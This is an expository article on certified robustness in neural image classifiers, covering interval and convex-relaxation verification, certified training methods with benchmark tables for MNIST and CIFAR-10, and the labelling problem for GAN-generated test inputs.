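# Certified robustness and accuracy on generated test inputs in neural classifiers

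## Image classifiers, small input changes and three ways of training

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. For some classifiers, a program called a verifier can prove that no change up to a stated size to a given test image will alter the answer. Researchers call this proof a certificate of robustness and the size it covers the radius, written ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate.

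A certificate covers the close neighbours of one known image, but people who use a classifier mostly care about images that did not exist when it was tested. Generative models, which are programs that learn from examples how to produce similar new ones, can supply such images with little effort. A generative model takes random numbers and, in many designs, the name of a class, and outputs a new image.

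Does high certified accuracy predict that a classifier will also be right on generated test inputs? The experiments that test this directly date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly use handwritten digits. Methods of training networks to be certifiably robust have improved a good deal since, with new results as recent as 2026.

### Scores, labels and test sets

The classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training sets their adjustable numbers, called weights. A network takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In a lecture from the University of Washington, a network scores a photograph of a cat at 0.92 for "cat", 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "iguana". Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, regardless of the margin.

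Researchers test a network on labelled images held back from training, called the test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Researchers use it to estimate the network's accuracy over all the images that the source could produce. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) puts the sampling error for 10,000 images at no more than one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. That calculation holds only if the new images come from the same source as the test images.

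Recht and colleagues tested how much this condition matters. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs from the web), following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The results gave little support to another explanation, that researchers had fitted their networks to the quirks of the old test images over a decade of use. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the newer ones, which had the most opportunity for such fitting, lost less accuracy than the older ones. Since accuracy can fall this much even when the procedure is carefully copied, an accuracy figure cannot be assumed to carry over to images from a generative model.

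### How far apart two images are

The size of a change to an image depends on the norm used to measure it. For example, one pixel of a two-pixel image might change by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, the size of this change is the largest single difference, 0.4. Under the Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, it is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

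The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm can differ on which of two changes to an image is larger. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, while flipping a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. A small limit on the maximum norm therefore allows a faint change to every pixel at once but not a large change to even one pixel.

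Work on certified training mostly uses the maximum norm. The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, where each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The MNIST radii are larger, but a person can still read a digit at 0.3 because the images are nearly pure black and white. The strokes can darken only to 0.7, and the background can brighten only to 0.3. At 0.5, every image could become the same uniform grey, so certificates for images of different classes would contradict one another.

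### Adversarial examples

Networks with high clean accuracy can misclassify images that look identical to ones they get right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found them by searching for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a wrong answer.

In their measurements, searched changes caused far more errors than larger random noise. One small network for classifying digits had a test error of 1.64%. Searched changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made it wrong on every image they tried. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3, about five times the size of the searched changes, caused errors on 5% of images.

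Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) work through the simplest case in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may shift each pixel by ε moves the score most by shifting every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by 3.92. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14, which is 28 times less. Real networks are not linear, so this explains only the tendency, but it fits the gap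 that Szegedy and colleagues measured.

### Standard, adversarial and certified training

Standard training uses unmodified examples only. A loss function L turns each answer into a number that is high when the correct class scores badly, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, D the source of the examples and f_θ(x) the network's scores. The formula does not refer to images close to x. Mądry and colleagues point out in the lecture notes that networks trained this way unsurprisingly do badly on changes chosen to cause errors.

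The alternative is to put the worst neighbour into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem, which for the maximum norm reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the change δ within the radius that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible for networks of useful size, so adversarial and certified training each replace it with something easier to compute.

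Adversarial training updates the weights on images altered by an attack, usually projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point within the radius, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, moves the image back within the radius if necessary, and repeats. It can miss the most harmful change, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and it kept ending at nearly the same loss, which gave them some reason to think that it seldom misses by much. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated changes that do far more harm. Adversarially trained classifiers are measured by empirical robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a given attack within the radius fails, which can overstate true robustness but never understate it.

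Certified training uses an upper bound on the maximum loss within the radius. It encloses all the outputs that the network could produce there in a larger, simpler set and takes the worst loss in that set. If this bound is low enough for an image, it proves that the network classifies the image correctly under every change within the radius. The strongest recent methods compromise between this bound and an attack-based loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) minimise a weighted mix of the two in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The mix is not itself an upper bound on the maximum loss, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

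The table compares the three ways of training for one seven-layer network design. The figures for standard and adversarial training come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training methods, and those for certified training come from Melis and colleagues. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Test set and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
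|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 99.50 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 91.27 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |

Compared with standard training, training for certified robustness lowers clean accuracy only slightly on images of digits but by 12 percentage points on photographs, even at the smaller of the two commonly used radii.

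The zeros reflect missing certificates, and a missing certificate does not show that an image is vulnerable. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten. The attack failed on 93.83% of the digits, so many of them may well be safe, though nobody has proved it. Verifiers run out of time on certifiably trained networks too. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen counts 2,994 timeouts in 60,000 verification tasks on such networks, with the same 1,000-second limit. Certified accuracy thus depends partly on the verifier and the computing time allowed.

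Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every method they compared did worse on the test set. Part of that drop may come from having less training data, if the final networks were also trained without the held-out images. Still, published certified accuracies are probably somewhat too high, even as estimates for new images from the original source.

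### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that certified accuracy predicts accuracy on generated images can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One possible link between certified robustness and accuracy on generated images is a guarantee that, given the certificates, accuracy on those images cannot fall below some figure. Clean accuracy gives a guarantee of this type, but a weak one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, recall the classical result that a network's accuracies on two sources differ by at most the distance between the sources, measured for example by total variation, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. At a distance of 0.5, a network with 99% accuracy on the old source is guaranteed only 49% on the new one, and at a distance of 1 the result guarantees nothing.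 Certificates might give a stronger guarantee, since each covers a neighbourhood of images that the test set does not contain. How much they help depends on how many generated images fall inside those neighbourhoods.

It can also mean a correlation across networks, in which those with higher certified accuracy tend to do better on generated images, whether or not anything guarantees it. For clean accuracy, such correlations can be very strong. Miller and colleagues trained networks and older kinds of classifier on data from one source, then compared each classifier's accuracy on that source with its accuracy on a different one. For 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a rebuilt version of it, a straight line on rescaled axes accounted for 99.7% of the variation. But the pattern can break down, as it did for tissue slides, where classifiers with 95% accuracy at the original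 hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new one.

Any correlation with certified accuracy depends heavily on which networks are plotted. The six certified training methods that Mao and colleagues tested on MNIST at radius 0.3 have certified accuracies between 93.64% and 93.95%, a difference of 31 images in 10,000. This is less than the sampling error of any one of the figures, so a correlation across those six would mean very little. Adding adversarially trained networks, which have almost no certificates, widens the range, but then the plot mostly compares two kinds of training.

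The most demanding reading is that certified accuracy adds information that clean accuracy lacks. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, explain the difficulty with two imaginary networks. One falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a new one, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the new images, though it lost far more. Their remedy is to work out from ordinary networks what accuracy on the new set usually goes with a given clean accuracy, and to count only the difference:

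$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

Here β is the usual accuracy on the new set and ρ is called effective robustness. If ordinary networks with 80% and 90% accuracy on the original set usually scored 70% and 80% on the new set, the first network would be 5 points above the usual accuracy and the second 4 points below.

Adversarially trained networks can score higher than expected from their clean accuracy and still score lower than ordinary networks. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. On one of their two video collections, the networks scored on average 6.7 points higher than their clean accuracy would predict. Yet for one common network design, adversarial training lowered the score on those frames by 8.5 points on average, because it had reduced clean accuracy so much. Certified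 training also reduces clean accuracy, so a certified network could make more mistakes on generated images than an ordinary one, even if its certificates carry real information about it.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, apply a similar correction to language models. They use a model's score on familiar data to predict its score on each of several unfamiliar test sets, then check whether beating the prediction on one set goes with beating it on another. The relation was positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others, and the same pair could give different results for different models. Their tests use sentences and involve no certificates, but they are a reason for caution about any result that rests on a single set of generated images.

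## How a convex relaxation yields certified accuracy

A classifier's answer changes only when another class overtakes the one in the lead. For an image x with correct class y, the margin against a rival class j is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival:

$$m_j(x') = f_\theta(x')_y - f_\theta(x')_j$$

Here x′ is any image in the ball around x, the set of images that differ from x by at most ε. If every margin is positive throughout the ball, the network classifies all of those images correctly. With ten classes, the correct class has nine rivals, so a verifier has to work out how low each of the nine margins can go.

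In the worst case, the time needed to find the exact minimum margin grows exponentially with the size of the network, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. But a verifier needs only a positive lower bound. If it proves that the margin never falls below 0.2, the certificate is valid whether the true minimum is 0.2 or 3. A convex relaxation, the larger and simpler set of outputs also used in certified training, provides such a bound because the lowest margin in this set is never higher than the true minimum.

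### A worked example with two neurons

Most of the arithmetic in these networks is linear, because each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear step between layers, usually the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit that computes this function is called a neuron.

Suppose that a network has a single input x, which may take any value from −1 to 1, and that its margin against the only rival is

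$$m(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

At least one of the two ReLU terms is always zero, and their sum is |x|. The margin is therefore 1.5 − |x|. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 1 and x = −1, so the network is safe on the whole range.

The simplest relaxation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is below zero, it cannot prove that the margin is positive. A margin of −0.5 is actually impossible, since both neurons would have to output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds include this case because they bound each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on x.

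The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU runs flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. In general, if a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output a satisfies three inequalities:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

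The third inequality describes the upper edge of the triangle. In the example, it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two right-hand sides add up to 1 whatever x is, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. This proves the network is safe, and here the bound equals the true minimum.

The triangle relaxation can also fail to certify a safe network. For example, the margin 0.6 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) on the same range has a true minimum of 0.1, at x = 0. The second neuron's input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the upper edge of its triangle is 0.75(x + 1). At x = 0 this edge is 0.75, while the neuron's real output is 0.5. The relaxed minimum is therefore 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, and because it is negative, the verifier cannot certify the network.

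This is why a missing certificate does not show that a network is fragile: the relaxation may simply be too loose.

### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

Minimising a margin under the triangle inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. But a network can have tens of thousands of neurons, and each image needs one program per rival class. Training would require solving these programs again every time the weights change.

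Wong and Kolter (2017) avoided this problem in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual program that maximises another. Any permitted solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter therefore skip the optimisation and write down one permitted solution directly. This takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, about as much work as computing the gradients in ordinary training.

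In effect, the backward pass replaces each bent ReLU with straight lines of slope u/(u − l) and traces their effect from the output back to the pixels. The result is a linear function that is never higher than the margin:

$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; a \cdot x' + b \;\ge\; a \cdot x + b - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

The vector a has one entry per pixel. The second step finds the worst change in the same way as an attack on a linear model, by shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the function. In the two-neuron example, the slopes ½ and −½ cancel, so a is zero and the bound is b = 1.5 − ½ − ½ = 0.5, which matches the linear program. On larger networks, the shortcut can give a lower value than the linear program.

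The slopes depend on l and u, so the verifier needs a range for every neuron before it can bound the margin. Wong and Kolter compute these ranges layer by layer with the same method. The bounds get looser from layer to layer, because a wide range in one layer makes the triangles larger and widens the ranges in the next.

They trained networks to minimise the loss implied by this bound. They proved that an MNIST digit classifier had a test error below 5.8% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, which means a certified accuracy above 94.2%. The best competing guarantee at the time was an error of at most 35%, from a method that worked only for two-layer networks.

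Wong and Kolter also use the bound on unlabeled images, comparing the class the network predicts with every other class. If every bound is positive, no image in the ball gets a different prediction, so the image cannot be an adversarial example made by a change within the radius. Otherwise the system flags it, though they acknowledge that some flagged images will be harmless. They also point out that the network can still misclassify an image that passes. The bound proves only that the prediction stays constant within the ball, so certified accuracy also requires a label.

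### Training with interval bounds

Interval bounds failed in the two-neuron example, yet they became the basis of the most successful training methods for networks of this kind. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed how to train with them in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Their method, usually shortened to IBP, describes the range of each quantity by its centre μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them as follows:

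$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r$$

The bars denote absolute values, so half-widths add and never cancel. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. In the two-neuron example, the network's input and the inputs to both neurons have centre 0 and half-width 1. After the ReLU, each range runs from 0 to 1, with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The margin then has centre 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and half-width 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The calculation takes about as much computation as classifying two images.

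Gowal and colleagues tighten the last step by bounding the difference between two scores directly. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and a rival scores 2h, where h lies between 1 and 2. If the verifier bounds each score separately, the correct class scores at least 3 and the rival at most 4, which only guarantees a margin of at least −1. Bounding the difference directly guarantees a margin of at least 1, because the difference is h.

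The bounds give a worst case in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and the other classes have their highest. Applying the usual loss function to these scores gives the worst-case loss. Training starts with the ordinary loss and a radius of zero. The worst-case loss then gradually gains weight, up to half of the total in the method's usual setting, while the radius grows to its target. Training was unstable without this gradual start.

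The bounds can be very loose for an arbitrary network, but training a network on them makes them tight. As one sign of this, Mao and colleagues estimated how many neurons in IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks have an input that can be either positive or negative within the ball of radius 2/255. Random sampling found that at least 0.97% of neurons do, and interval bounds show that at most 1.26% can. The rest behave linearly throughout the ball, so the triangle relaxation introduces no error for them.

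With IBP, Gowal and colleagues reduced the best proven error on MNIST at radius 0.3 from 19.32% to 8.05%, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. They computed these figures after training with a slower, exact verifier, and counted every image it could not settle within the time limit as an error.

CROWN-IBP (2020) combines both kinds of bound. It uses intervals for the hidden layers, then computes linear bounds backward from the final scores, much as the dual bound does. According to Mao and colleagues, each training step takes about four times as long as in standard training, compared with twice as long for IBP. The extra precision does not reliably produce better networks.

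### Losses that include an attack

The interval loss can be far above the true worst-case loss, so most methods since 2023 aim for a value between the interval loss and the loss that an attack reaches. De Palma calls a loss expressive if adjusting a single parameter can move it continuously from the attack's loss to the proven bound.

SABR first runs an attack to find a harmful image in the ball, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that image. The width of the box controls the compromise. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, the best box had a radius one tenth of the full radius for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and eight tenths for MNIST at 0.3.

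TAPS divides the network into two parts. It passes intervals through the first part, then runs an attack on the second part within the resulting ranges. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from the small box that SABR uses.

MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

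The best weight τ on the interval bound was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 for MNIST at 0.3. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.2 and the interval bound is 20, the weighted average is about 0.4, and half of that comes from the bound.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network, the student, learns to imitate. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student to reproduce the numbers that the teacher computes just before its final layer. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, works with the probabilities that the two networks assign to the classes:

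$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher receives the original image x, and the student receives an attacked version, x_adv. Melis and colleagues show that matching the teacher gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the best margin between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2. In adversarial training with ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother, but they do not test this explanation separately.

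### Why a complete verifier runs after training

These mixed losses are not upper bounds, so a separate verifier has to produce the certificates, and a simple one is not enough for these networks. Mao and colleagues ran verifiers of increasing precision on the same CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that each verifier certified.

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
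|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

With interval bounds alone, the MTL-IBP network would have very low certified accuracy. Changing only the verifier raises that accuracy by nearly 64 percentage points, and the network is the best of the five.

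Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a change that causes an error in every case. The usual technique, branch and bound, takes a problem that a relaxation cannot solve and splits it into easier ones. In the two-neuron example, the verifier can treat negative and positive x separately. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, so interval bounds give a margin of at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The other half works the same way, so interval bounds succeed on both halves although they failed on the whole range.

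In a real network, the verifier splits on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Each split can double the number of cases, so a hundred undecided neurons could produce 2¹⁰⁰. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but verifying some images still takes impractically long. Mao and colleagues therefore try interval and CROWN-IBP bounds first and run the complete verifier only on the images that remain.

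For certifiably trained networks, the choice of complete verifier hardly matters. Mao and colleagues compared two verifiers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and got different results from them on only 15 of 10,000 images. The time limit also matters less than one might expect. Kaulen and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and reached the same conclusions about which methods were best. For their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, this cut the total computation from 1,311 to 208 hours.

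Adversarially trained networks are much harder to verify. De Palma gave a complete verifier up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images. It certified 1.2% of them for his teacher network at radius 2/255 and none for the teacher at 8/255. Attacks on the same teachers failed on 73.26% of the whole test set at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255. The true robustness of the 2/255 teacher could therefore be almost anywhere between about 1% and 73%. The student that learned from this teacher was certified on 64.4% of the same 500 images.

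### Certified accuracy and its limits

Certified accuracy can now be defined precisely. For n test images x_i with correct classes y_i, let m̲_j(x_i) be the lower bound that the verifier proves for the margin against class j over the ball around x_i. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \underline{m}_j(x_i) > 0 \ \text{ for every } j \ne y_i \,\big\}\Big|$$

True robust accuracy has the same definition with the exact minimum in place of the proven bound. If the proven bound is positive, the exact minimum is positive as well, so every certified image is truly robust. The ball also contains the unmodified image itself, so the network must classify every truly robust image correctly. Hence

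$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{truly robust} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Empirical robust accuracy lies between the last two. Gowal and colleagues give an example of an attack that missed a harmful change. They attacked a small network on an image of an eight, using a radius of 0.1 and taking 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same radius found an image that it classified as a two.

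With both a certified and an empirical figure, one can narrow down the true value. For the AD-CERT network on MNIST at radius 0.3, the 10,000 test images divide as follows:

- The verifier certified 9,398.
- For 66, the verifier found no proof and the attack found no error.
- The network classified 421 correctly until an attack changed them.
- It misclassified 115 without any change.

True robust accuracy is therefore between 93.98% and 94.64%. These inequalities hold for one network, one radius and one set of images. A network with higher certified accuracy than another need not have higher clean accuracy, and the inequalities do not cover images outside the balls.

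### Current figures for digits and photographs

The next two tables give clean accuracy, empirical robust accuracy and certified accuracy, in percent. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, and most of the others come from Mao and colleagues. The CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six training runs. PGD is ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and EDAC is a more recent variant.

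**MNIST**

| Training | Clean (0.1) | Empirical (0.1) | Certified (0.1) | Clean (0.3) | Empirical (0.3) | Certified (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.50 | – | – | 99.50 | – | – |
| Adversarial, PGD | 99.47 | 98.97 | about 0 | 99.43 | 93.83 | about 0 |
| Adversarial, EDAC | 99.58 | 98.95 | about 0 | 99.51 | 95.02 | about 0 |
| IBP | 98.87 | 98.27 | 98.26 | 98.54 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
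| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 | 98.23 | 98.21 | 98.48 | 94.29 | 93.90 |
| SABR | 99.08 | 98.47 | 98.40 | 98.66 | 94.46 | 93.68 |
| TAPS | 99.16 | 98.58 | 98.52 | 98.56 | 94.66 | 93.95 |
| STAPS | 99.11 | 98.50 | 98.47 | 98.74 | 94.36 | 93.64 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |

**CIFAR-10**

| Training | Clean (2/255) | Empirical (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Clean (8/255) | Empirical (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
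|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 | – | – | 91.27 | – | – |
| Adversarial, PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Adversarial, EDAC | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 | 49.96 | 35.69 | 35.25 |
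| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 | 51.49 | 35.54 | 35.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in all four settings, but the differences on MNIST are negligible. At radius 0.3, it leads TAPS by three images, and Kaulen and colleagues later reached 94.00% at that radius with plain IBP just by choosing better training settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.67 percentage points. Chance differences between training runs would usually be smaller, since the standard deviation was 0.37 when Mao and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times.

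Results also depend on who runs a method. Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and certified 59.80% at radius 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's average. They concede that more tuning might close part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues improved several older methods by retuning them. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, they raised clean accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33% and certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% at 1/255, ahead of AD-CERT's 28.19%.

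Progress has been uneven since the first IBP networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% certified accuracy in 2018, and the best figure in the table is less than four points higher. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 91.95% to about 94%. The largest gains are at 2/255, where AD-CERT is about nine points ahead of IBP in certified accuracy and almost twelve in clean accuracy.

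The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certifiably trained networks had a certificate for each MNIST image at radius 0.3. All six had one for 9,180 images, and none had one for 452. If the failures had been independent, almost every image would have had at least one certificate. The networks differed on only the remaining 368 images, so certified accuracy on this test set depends far more on the images than on which of the six methods was used.

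### Certificates from other constructions

Some networks provide certificates without a relaxation because their design limits how fast the scores can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) survey these Lipschitz-bounded networks in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Suppose that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. Within radius ε, the correct score can then fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the prediction is certified if the correct score leads every rival by more than 2ε. Checking this takes one forward pass, the ordinary calculation of the scores. One such network, SortNet, has the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 40.39% and its clean accuracy is 54.84%. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the recent methods in the table.

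Randomized smoothing certifies a vote among noisy copies of an image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to every pixel, uses 100 noisy copies to pick the most frequent answer, and uses 10,000 more to estimate how often the network gives that answer. It then computes a lower limit p on that frequency, with a 0.1% risk of setting it too high. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 the radius is 0.32, and below p = 0.5 the classifier gives no answer. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the vote, so the network's answer for a single image may still change. The radius is also measured in the Euclidean norm, in which a change of 2/255 to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image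 already has size 0.43. Mao and colleagues compared their results with a 2024 smoothing method that its developers had evaluated under the maximum norm. The smoothing method's best certified accuracies were 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, against 64.41% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

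## Generated test inputs and the problem of their true labels

Certified accuracy is computed on labeled test images, but a generated image has only an intended label, the class someone asked the generative model to produce. The image usually shows that class, but sometimes it shows a different digit or an unreadable smear. When a classifier's prediction differs from the intended label, the error may come from either the classifier or the generative model, and someone has to look at the image to find out which.

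Most of the experiments use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator fail more often. A conditional GAN also takes a class as input. Its output is written g(z, y), where z is the latent vector and y is the intended label.

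### Four kinds of test input

Test inputs differ in where they come from and in whether someone chose them because a particular classifier gets them wrong.

| | From scratch, by a generative model | By altering a test image |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without regard to the classifier | Plain sample | Scripted corruption |
| Chosen to make the classifier fail | Searched input | Perturbed test image |

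A scripted corruption, such as blur or artificial fog, follows a fixed procedure. Perturbed test images include the adversarial examples described earlier. Some inputs are harder to assign to one of these types.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) adjust a generator's weights until its images fool a given classifier. Although they then draw latent vectors at random, the resulting images are searched inputs rather than plain samples, because the classifier influenced the generator. Random images from an ordinary generator are also searched inputs if researchers keep only those that the classifier gets wrong.

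Inputs found by searching a generator can also be perturbed test images. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a "generator" could return stored test images, with z as the number of the image. If the search can only add a little noise to that image, it is much like projected gradient descent. A certificate may then cover the resulting images, because each lies within a known distance of a test image.

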